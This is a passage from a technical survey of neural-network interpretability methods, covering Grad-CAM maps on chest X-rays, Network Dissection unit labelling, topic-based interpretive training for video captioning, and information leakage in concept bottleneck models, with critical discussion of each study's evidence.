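Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the maps or the networks were responsible for the gap. Poor estimates of the class weights are an unlikely cause, because Grad-CAM uses the true weights up to a constant in a standard DenseNet. The gap might come from the coarse grid or from networks that relied on areas outside the outlines. The maps also matched the outlines better when the networks were more confident, so the maps are least dependable on the uncertain cases where a doctor might most want help.

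### Naming the units of X-ray networks

Labels for a network's units might show what it detected in a region, if a map can't. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, applied Network Dissection to DenseNets trained on chest X-rays. They compared each unit's strongest activations with boxes from doctors' annotations of eight diseases, and with outlines of diseases, parts of the lungs and medical devices from a COVID-19 dataset. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with a concept reached 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that threshold when about 8% of each overlaps the other.

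A network trained on CheXpert had 65 such detectors. When the group gave more weight to rare diseases in training, the number rose to 100, with many more for pneumonia and three times as many for consolidation. The diagnoses did not improve despite the additional detectors.

Other networks learned only whether a patient was healthy. Without extra weight for the rarer class, most of their detectors matched an enlarged heart or an enlarged central part of the chest. With the extra weight, detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis also appeared, although nobody had given these networks disease names. In another network, which rated the severity of COVID-19, the unit that contributed most to the score in several severe cases was labelled "consolidation". Doctors would find that explanation more informative than a bright patch on the lung.

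The labels do not establish that a unit detects a disease, because Khakzar and colleagues calculated the IoU for each disease only on images that contained it. A unit that responds to every heart, healthy or not, would overlap with the annotated area in patients with an enlarged heart and could be labelled "cardiomegaly". Similarly, a unit that responds to the lower lung could be labelled "consolidation". Checking how the units respond in healthy patients would help to distinguish those that detect disease from those that detect anatomy.

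### Newer results from clinics

Some newer studies report much better agreement with doctors, but they mostly come from researchers assessing their own networks. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified chest X-rays. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but also found visible signs that artefacts had influenced 9%. A network can therefore give the right diagnosis even when its map shows signs of a fault. Reviewing only correct predictions also leaves the maps for incorrect ones unexamined.

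Doctors' opinions of the maps vary too. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at three or more out of five. Six rated it lower, and their concerns included inaccurate explanations and the risk that a map would bias the reader.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compares its maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images and reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. It also reports that the maps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But each radiologist saw every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scan a second time.

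## Network Dissection: labelling units by overlap with annotated concepts

Khakzar and colleagues labelled the units of their X-ray networks with Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for networks that recognise everyday objects and scenes. In an earlier study of scene networks, the MIT group had asked people to name the units, but this is slow for a network with thousands of units, and two people may describe the same unit differently. Network Dissection picks each name from a fixed list by comparing the places where a unit is most active with annotations of the same images. Bau and colleagues used it to compare networks and to test whether it makes sense to label single units at all.

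### A dataset of 1,197 concepts

The names come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which combines five existing image collections. In their conference talk, Bau and colleagues say it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts of six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
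| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

(The six counts add up to 1,376. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some words may belong to more than one kind.)

The annotations outline objects, parts and materials, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the black left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The group merged synonyms, dropped 29 overly general words such as "machine", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

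### From activations to a label

The procedure requires no training. It runs every Broden image through the network and collects the activations of unit $k$ at all positions of its feature maps. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with weak activations get masks about as large as units with strong ones.

The next step enlarges each feature map to the size of the image by interpolation and marks the pixels where the value reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region annotated with concept $c$, the score of the unit for that concept is

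$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The numerator and denominator are totals over many images, so a unit's score for "lamp" falls whenever it is active in an image without lamps. The X-ray study removed this penalty by scoring each disease only on images that contained it. Broden's rule is also somewhat lenient, because the totals include only images with at least one annotation of the same kind as the concept, such as a texture label when the concept is a texture.

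Each unit takes its highest-scoring concept as its label, and it counts as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues rate a whole layer by counting its unique detectors, which are the different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the count.

### What a score of 0.05 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total, a concept covers 9,000, and they share 500. Together they cover 9,500 pixels, so the IoU is 500/9,500 = 0.053 and the unit counts as a detector, even though it misses 94% of the concept and half of its mask lies outside the concept.

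A very different unit could get the same score. If its mask and the concept each covered 1,000 pixels and shared 100, the IoU would be 100/1,900, also 0.053, but only a tenth of the mask would lie on the concept. A reader can't tell from the score alone which of these two units a label describes.

The fixed threshold also limits how high a score can be. The mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, however good the unit is. If a concept covers 5% of them, a mask that lies entirely on the concept has an IoU of 0.5/5 = 0.10. For a concept that covers more than 12.5%, the limit is below 0.04, so no unit could count as its detector. The limit is only approximate for most concepts, because a unit may be more active than usual in the images that count towards the score. In the first example above, the limit is 1,000/9,000 = 0.11, and the unit reached about half of it. Scores are also limited for very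 rare concepts, because the mask is much larger than the concept.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined the choice of threshold in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study. They report that a tighter threshold identifies fewer objects, while a looser one gives more units general labels such as colours and textures. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown".

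*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found the same shift towards colours in 100 randomly chosen units. The paper attributes the shift to units recognising different concepts at different levels of activation. Larger masks alone don't explain it, since they also overlap more with small concepts. A Network Dissection label describes the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses, so weaker responses may need a different label.

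IoU is a reasonable way to choose labels, but other rules seem to be better. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring rules on units whose correct concept was already known, in both vision and language networks. A rule got 1 if it ranked every correct pairing of unit and concept above every wrong one, and about 0 if it ranked them at random. IoU got 0.81 on average, and the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept, used as a scoring rule, got 0.88.

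### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels with the same 15-image test used for the earlier human labels, on units from an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories. They included only units whose human-written labels had already convinced raters, and called these units interpretable. The raters did not know whether a label was human or automatic.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
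|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer. The paper calls the automatic labels comparable to human ones at this layer, which is generous given the 20-point gap. However, the comparison favours the human labels, because a unit only qualified if raters had already accepted its human label once. The study has no results for the automatic labels of the other 62 units, some of which may be good.

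The extended study breaks the figures down by kind of concept. For the 114 object units in conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for the 21 scene units (86% against 81%) but much worse for the 23 texture units (39% against 96%).

The scoring rule may partly explain the texture labels. The method labelled one conv4 unit "chequered", but people described it as a window detector. The method scores "chequered" only on images with texture labels, so the unit's responses to windows in street scenes don't lower the score.

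### Rotating the units

With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, some units will match one by chance. Szegedy and colleagues had also raised doubts that single units are special, reporting in 2013 that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, labelling unit 13 would make no more sense than labelling a mixture of units 13, 40 and 200.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's activations. Take a layer with two units, one that responds to lamps (with activation $a$) and one that responds to grass ($b$). A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

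$$r_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new unit $r_1$ responds to both lamps and grass, so neither label fits it well. The rotation loses no information, because the original units can be recovered as $a = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A network that first undoes the rotation gives the same class scores as the original.

The group applied a random rotation to all 256 conv5 units of the scene-trained AlexNet, so that each new unit mixed all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. With smaller rotations, it fell gradually as the rotation increased. The group repeated the test ten times each on networks trained on 365 scene categories and on ImageNet, and again found a drop. The drop was smaller for ImageNet, where there were fewer detectors to begin with.

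Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They retrained the layers above the rotation from scratch and got 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. A network can therefore classify well without units that match human concepts, and you can't tell from its accuracy whether it has them.

Arbitrary mixtures of units produced only a fifth as many unique detectors as the original units, which is good evidence that most labels are not chance matches with a long list of concepts. The experiment also shows a weakness in naming units from their top images. Some rotated units looked like consistent head detectors in the images that activated them most, but their IoU across the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head units.

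The experiment can't show that a single unit is the best match for a concept. Random rotations mix all 256 units at once, which makes them a weak comparison. A deliberately chosen combination of a few units might match "lamp" better than any single unit, a possibility that later work on combining units tested.

### Why the units might be special

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical reason for the result. They ask which changes to a layer's values before the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, have an equivalent change after it.

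Swapping two units is one such change, because it has the same effect before or after the ReLU. Doubling a unit is another, but mixing units is not. For example, two units might have values (3, −1) on one image and (3, −2) on another. The ReLU turns both pairs into (3, 0). Suppose that, before the ReLU, we instead replace the values $u$ and $v$ with $u-v$ and $u+v$, which is a rotation apart from a constant factor. The two images then give (4, 2) and (5, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. No later calculation could get both results from (3, 0), so this rotation has no equivalent after the ReLU.

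Godfrey and colleagues prove that, among linear changes that can be reversed, only reorderings and positive rescalings of the units have an equivalent. These changes keep every unit separate, so the ReLU singles out the individual units among all possible directions. (Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU, which is why later layers could undo it.)

If the ReLU is the reason that rotation reduces the number of interpretable units, the effect should vanish without it. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. When they retrained the network without the ReLU at the end of its blocks, the number did not fall. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, the number rose. Before rotation, the retrained ResNet-50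 and ConvNeXt both had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

The modified ResNet is the more informative case, because ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways. So labelling single units has some justification in layers that end in a ReLU, as in AlexNet and VGG, but needs a separate argument in other layers. The proof also explains only why the directions of single units differ from other directions, not why training should align them with things like lamps and dogs.

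### What changes the number of detectors

The extended study measures the shift from simple patterns in low layers to objects in high ones. According to the human labels, 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 detected colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in conv5 detected objects. The automatic labels show the same trend.

Bau and colleagues then compared the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layers of different networks. The two papers chart most of these counts without printing them, so the comparisons below are mainly rankings. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, although GoogLeNet ranked above VGG when both were trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet.

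Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but deeper networks also tend to have more units, and each unit is another chance to match a new concept. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet. They concede that counting distinct concepts may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

In an experiment with wider layers, the group removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 to 768 units and added global average pooling. The new network had many more unique detectors, and its accuracy was only about half a point lower. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts, so width alone probably doesn't account for ResNet's lead. The first step also changed the layers after conv5, so it is hard to credit the gain in detectors to width.

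The training task strongly affects which concepts a network's units detect. Some networks were trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or adding colour to grey images. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input images were grey. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors. Bau and colleagues infer that units come to represent whatever the task requires, which fits the earlier finding that scene networks have the most units for objects that distinguish scenes.

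Other experiments changed how AlexNet learned the 205 scene categories:

- **Starting weights.** Three repeats with new random weights gave similar numbers of detectors and nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%.
- **Dropout.** This technique switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Without it, accuracy was 49.2%, and there were more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.
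- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales each unit's activations during training. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. The group suspects that it makes it easier for a network to rotate its activations during training, but did not test this.
- **Training time.** Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images.

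Training a network on a new task can also make its units' labels wrong. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their concept. Among the other 117, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

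Networks with more object detectors usually had better features for a new task, recognising 40 human actions, but the relationship was loose. The best result came from ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than ResNet-152 trained on scenes.

### Explaining one prediction

Labelled units can help explain a single classification. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the 40 actions from the pooled features of the scene-trained ResNet-152. They then ranked the units by their contribution to the score, which is again weight times pooled activation. For each of the top units, they gave its label and the region of the photograph where it was most active.

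The top units for a photograph that the classifier correctly called "fishing" were labelled person, tree, river and water. Those for a photograph of "gardening" were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier misclassified another gardening picture as "cutting vegetables", which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a unit labelled "table" that responded to the ground.

The contributions are exact, but the labels are less certain. "Plate" is a strange reason to classify a photograph as gardening, and the unit may have responded to something round, such as a flowerpot. The explanation also shows only four of 2,048 units and omits how much they contribute to the score. Finally, the highlighted regions use a looser threshold than the labels. A label is based on the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations across the whole dataset, whereas a region shows the top 20% within one photograph.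 Every photograph will therefore have a highlighted region, even if the unit is far less active there than in the images used to label it.

### Objections to the labels

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept that is annotated in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the original paper, and the extended study gives examples. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, so a unit that detects corners would get no label or a misleading one. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might overlap too little with "chair" to count as a chair detector. The method also misses groups of units that represent a concept jointly, and the enlarged activation maps may be misaligned by a few pixels. A unit without a label may therefore still be meaningful, and the number of detectors found depends on the dataset as well as the network.

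The most thorough critique of the overlap scores is a philosophy paper, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023). It points out that even the best units shown in the original paper have an IoU of only about 0.3, and that that paper gives no reason for setting the cut-off at 0.04. Even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

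Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. The fixed mask size keeps scores low, so even a perfect unit couldn't score above about 0.29 for a concept that covers 1.7% of the pixels. Where several units detect one object, they may also respond to different versions of it, as Zhou and colleagues often found for units with the same label. But the cut-off remains a problem. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of the networks unchanged, which supports the comparisons between networks but doesn't justify the label of a particular unit with a score of 0.05.

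Freiesleben's deeper objection is about what it means to represent a concept. He argues that the unit must be active when the concept is present, and that removing or changing the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Overlap scores address only the first condition. A unit could be active on every airplane and still have no influence on whether the network predicts "airport".

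Bau and colleagues state in the original paper that their score does not measure how well a unit discriminates between classes. On their project page, they call the interpretable units found so far "just a hint". Testing whether the network relies on these units requires switching them off and measuring how much its performance drops, which the MIT group did in later work.

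## Training units to carry topics from human descriptions: Dong et al. (2017)

Network Dissection labels units after training, so it can only find concepts that a network has learned. Dong, Su and colleagues changed the training so that units would learn human concepts, in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (2017). Their network writes captions for short videos, and they took the concepts from people's descriptions of the training clips.

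### From video frames to a sentence

The network has an encoder, which turns a clip into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns these lists into a sentence. The encoder takes 28 evenly spaced frames and passes each one through GoogLeNet, whose weights stay fixed. This gives 1,024 numbers per frame, which represent the still image but not movement between frames.

A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds that information. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The bidirectional version processes the frames forwards and backwards, so its output for frame $i$, the feature vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, depends on the whole clip. The units in this study are the elements of $\mathbf{v}_i$, not convolutional channels.

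The decoder is another LSTM and writes one word at a time. Before word $t$, an attention step gives each frame a weight $\alpha_i^t$, and the decoder receives the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i^t \mathbf{v}_i$ together with the previous word. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the decoder can draw mostly on the frames that show a dog before it writes "dog". A softmax then gives a probability for every possible next word. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to make the human captions as probable as possible.

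### Topics as a training target

Each clip has about 40 English descriptions, which the group joined into one document. The group then applied latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic. The user chooses only the number of topics, and the group chose 100.

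The researchers named the topics after their most probable words. The "dog" topic is fairly coherent, with "dog", "tail", "barking", "wagging" and "small", but the "walking" topic includes "race" and "turtle", and one of the topics for men includes "unique" and "bare". LDA finds words that people use together, which need not describe one visual concept, so a unit that learned the "walking" topic perfectly might also respond to turtles.

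For each clip, a binary vector $\mathbf{s}$ has a 1 for every topic that occurs in the descriptions and a 0 for every other topic. The training then minimises

$$L = -\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) + \lambda \,\big\| f(\bar{\mathbf{v}}) - \mathbf{s} \big\|^2 .$$

The first term is the usual caption error for clip $\mathbf{x}$ and human caption $\mathbf{y}$. The second, the interpretive loss, is the squared distance between the true topics and those that a function $f$ predicts from $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$, the average of the feature vectors over all frames. For a clip with a dog and no dancing, the true values for the dog and dancing topics are (1, 0). If $f$ predicts (0.7, 0.2), these topics add 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 to the squared distance. Dong et al. set $\lambda$ to 0.1, the value that worked best on the validation clips.

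The simplest $f$ would be the identity, which would make each feature a copy of one topic. Dong and colleagues rejected it because a caption needs details that the topics leave out. A very complex $f$, however, could compute the topics even from features that nobody could interpret. They settled on a two-layer perceptron, which takes weighted sums of the features, applies a nonlinear step and takes weighted sums again.

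The drawback of this compromise is that the perceptron $f$ can compute "dog" from a single unit or from a mixture of fifty. If one rotated the features, as Bau and colleagues did in their test of Network Dissection, the first layer of $f$ could undo the rotation and leave the interpretive loss unchanged. The loss therefore rewards features from which $f$ can compute the topics, whether or not each topic has its own unit. If single units do come to carry topics, something other than this loss must be the cause, perhaps the LSTM, which processes some of its values unit by unit, much as a ReLU does.

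### Finding a unit for each topic

To match units with topics, the group used a rule it called prediction difference maximisation. For every topic $i$ in a clip's descriptions, the rule sets each unit to zero in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers the topic's prediction most:

$$j_i^* = \arg\max_j \Big( [f(\bar{\mathbf{v}})]_i - [f(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\setminus j})]_i \Big).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\setminus j}$ is the average feature vector with unit $j$ set to zero. Suppose $f$ predicts "dog" at 0.9 with all units, 0.3 without unit 12 and 0.8 without unit 40. The differences are 0.6 and 0.1, so unit 12 gets the label "dog" for that clip. Repeating this over all the training clips gives each topic one or more units. Some units are matched to several topics, but Dong et al. kept only one as the label for simplicity, so a unit labelled "dog" may matter just as much for "grass".

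Dong and colleagues used the prediction difference instead of activation maximisation, the older approach, because some of their units represent actions such as eating or playing, which a still image patch can't show. Activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to, while the prediction difference measures how much $f$ depends on the unit.

The rule always picks a unit, however weak the match. If the largest difference for "dog" were 0.02, the unit with that difference would still get the label. A minimum difference, like the cut-off in Network Dissection, would prevent this.

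The rule can also miss the right units when several carry the same information. If units 12 and 40 both respond to dogs and $f$ needs only one of them, removing either alone leaves the prediction at 0.9. The label then goes to some other unit whose removal lowers the prediction to 0.85. Removing units in groups would reveal the overlap, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Setting a unit to zero can also raise its activation, because the outputs of a standard LSTM lie between −1 and 1 and a unit may start at, say, −0.8. A more fundamental problem is that $f$ plays no part in writing the caption, so a unit may be essential for predicting the topic "dog" but have no effect on the decoder.

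### Captions, actions and histograms

The experiments used 1,970 YouTube clips, with 1,200 for training, 100 for validation and 670 for testing. The group compared its network, LSTM-I, with LSTM-B, which has the same design but no interpretive loss. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with the human ones, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms. The table includes h-RNN, the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

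| Network | METEOR | BLEU | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-B, no interpretive loss | 0.295 | 0.416 | GoogLeNet |
| LSTM-I, with interpretive loss | 0.297 | 0.446 | GoogLeNet |
| h-RNN | 0.311 | 0.443 | VGG |
| h-RNN | 0.326 | 0.499 | VGG and motion |

The interpretive loss raised BLEU by 0.030 but METEOR by only 0.002. Dong and colleagues call the BLEU gain significant, though they report no repeated training runs. Their claim to state-of-the-art performance holds only for BLEU and only among methods that use single-frame features. It is safer to conclude that the topics did not make the captions worse, which is still useful because people often assume that interpretability reduces accuracy.

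The group also tested whether the features helped to recognise 11 actions, such as biking and diving, in another 1,600 clips. It kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its features. Accuracy was 91.13% with LSTM-I's encoder (729 of 800 test clips) and 88.50% with LSTM-B's (708 clips). A network of the same design that learned the actions from scratch reached 90.13% (721 clips). LSTM-I's lead of 21 clips over LSTM-B is suggestive. Its lead of eight clips over the network trained from scratch could easily be due to chance, so it hardly supports the claim that the topic features are better than features learned for the task.

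The evidence for interpretability consists of example charts. For each of the topics "dog", "girl", "walk" and "dance", Dong et al. averaged the features of the test clips with that topic. The averages peak sharply at a few units in LSTM-I but not in LSTM-B. Other charts show the activity of units over the course of single clips. In one, the "horse" unit is inactive in the first frame but active later, and in another, the "woman" unit is active only in the third frame.

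These charts can't show how many of the 100 topics have a clear unit. A peak in the average for dog clips also doesn't rule out the same peak for cat clips. The group could have measured how well each unit's activation separates clips with its topic from clips without it, and compared the results for LSTM-I and LSTM-B. (In a second study from 2017, it tested unit labels with adversarial images.)

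### Letting users correct a mistake

If the units carry topics, a user should be able to fix a caption by naming what it left out. For example, if the network describes a clip of a polar bear without mentioning the bear, the user supplies the topic "polar bear" and the program looks up the units with that label. It then raises their activations by their average in training clips with that topic, which turns the features $\mathbf{v}$ into corrected features $\mathbf{v}^*$.

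To make the correction last, the program then trains the encoder to produce the corrected features by itself. It minimises

$$\|\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}^*\|^2 + \mu \,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{v}'$ are the new features and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the encoder's old and new weights. The second term keeps the weights close to their old values so that one correction does not disrupt the rest of the network.

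Dong and colleagues wanted to test whether a correction would carry over to new clips, but they had trouble finding two test clips with the same mistake. They therefore cut each of 20 badly captioned clips in half. After they corrected the network on the first halves, it wrote better captions for the second halves of 17 clips. On the full test set, BLEU rose slightly to 0.449 and METEOR to 0.298, so the corrections did no general harm. The rise is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the test set included the 20 corrected clips.

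Because the second half of a clip usually shows the same animal in the same place as the first, the result shows only that a correction lasts for the rest of that clip. It doesn't establish that the network will recognise a polar bear in a new clip, and it falls far short of supporting the paper's statement that similar errors will never occur again. The test also had no control, such as raising randomly chosen units or retraining the network on a correct caption, so it can't establish that the labels made the difference. It is still the paper's best evidence that the labelled units affect the captions, because the program changed units that the decoder takes as input.

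### Making the concepts a bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took a stricter approach, close to the identity mapping that Dong's group had rejected. Their networks have a layer with one unit per concept. One part predicts the concepts from the image, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A user who sees that the network has wrongly predicted a bone spur in an X-ray can change that unit's value and get a new diagnosis.

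Koh and colleagues point out that when concepts are only an additional training target, changing a predicted concept has no effect on the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the prediction. The same is true of the topic predictions from $f$ in the captioning network. Dong's group avoided this problem by changing the features that $f$ and the decoder share, but how well this works depends on how good the unit labels are.

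Koh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The other was recognising the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011 with 112 attributes, such as a black wing. They trained the networks in three ways:

- **Independent.** The two parts learn separately, and the answer part learns from the true concepts.
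- **Sequential.** The concept part learns first, and the answer part then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together, with a weight that sets the importance of the concepts relative to the answer.

The table compares them with an ordinary network and with one that uses concepts only as an additional target. The knee error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

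| Network | Knee error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as an additional target | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on knees. The model in the last row is closest to Dong's design and has the lowest error on birds, which supports the earlier finding that such a target doesn't have to make a network worse.

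The study also gives a reason to train a network on concepts rather than look for them afterwards. The group used linear classifiers, one per attribute, to read the 112 bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations, and got 9.3% of them wrong. The bottleneck networks got about 3% wrong.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This simulates an expert who never makes a mistake, so real users would probably gain less. When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, correcting them made the knee predictions slightly worse. On birds, corrections helped the independent and sequential networks but not the standard joint one, which is strange if a unit's value really means "the wing is black".

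### Concept scores that carry something else

A concept unit usually outputs a score, such as a probability of 0.93, and the exact number can contain information that the concept itself does not. Researchers call this information leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give an example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two concepts can't be used to distinguish them. But joint training could teach the network to output 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail when it sees a cat, and the reverse when it sees a dog. Both concepts would count as correct for either animal, but the difference between the scores would reveal which animal it was.

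This also explains why corrections can fail. Setting "fur" to 1 is correct, but it erases the small difference that the answer part used.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the knee networks. They trained networks each using only one of the ten concepts. Predictors that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 of a joint network with all ten concepts. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the network's score. A score that predicts the diagnosis so much better than the true value must contain other information about the diagnosis.

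Their other objection came from saliency maps. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. This evidence is weaker, as Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck networks. The bird labels also contribute to the problem, because every image of a species has the same attributes, assigned by majority vote. A network can then predict a crow's leg colour by recognising the crow from its head, even when the legs are hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes this point and calls for tests on datasets that label each image separately.

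The problem remains even when the concept part is trained separately from the task, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The true concepts are useless for this, so the expected accuracy was 50%, but the network reached 69%.

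This is possible because the scores, though low, still vary with an image's distance from the concept network's boundary, so they indicate roughly where the image lies among the other digits. This could seriously mislead users, because a predicted score for "increased tremor" can help a network diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremor itself is unrelated to the disease in the data.

The experiment used sequential training, in which the answer part learns from the scores. With independent training, it would have learned from the true values, which were always "no", so it could not have done better than chance. This fits Margeloiu and colleagues' view that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended.

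### Binary concepts and side channels

The obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. Havasi and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy and proposed two additions to recover it. One predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. After predicting "fur", for example, the network can rule out "scales". The table gives their results on birds, where "all concepts right" means that all 112 were correct at once.

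| Network | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, little weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Binary concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Binary concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Havasi and colleagues argue that a network with poor concept accuracy could only achieve good species accuracy through leakage. The first row is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because a classifier could still recognise most species despite a few wrong attributes. If a network got each concept right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 112 right in only about 3% of images. Their correction test is more convincing. The sequential and joint networks got worse as the researchers supplied true concepts, and still made mistakes when given all of them, while the networks with binary concepts improved.

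The similarity of the two figures in the last row is also somewhat suspicious, because every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so a network that recognises the species can get all of them right at once. Predicting concepts in sequence may have made that easier. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's warning score, the same change improved concept accuracy only from 38.7% to 41.0%.

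The other addition is a side channel, a set of unnamed units (100 for the bird images) that carry information the concepts miss. Users can include the side channel for better accuracy or leave it out when the concepts alone must explain the answer. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct the network. The interpretability objection is fair when the channel is in use, but Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked well with it. The 2024 paper also warns that binary concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found such leakage with meaningless random concepts, because enough yes-or-no answers can identify an image quite precisely, whatever the questions are.

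### Measuring leakage, and accepting some of it

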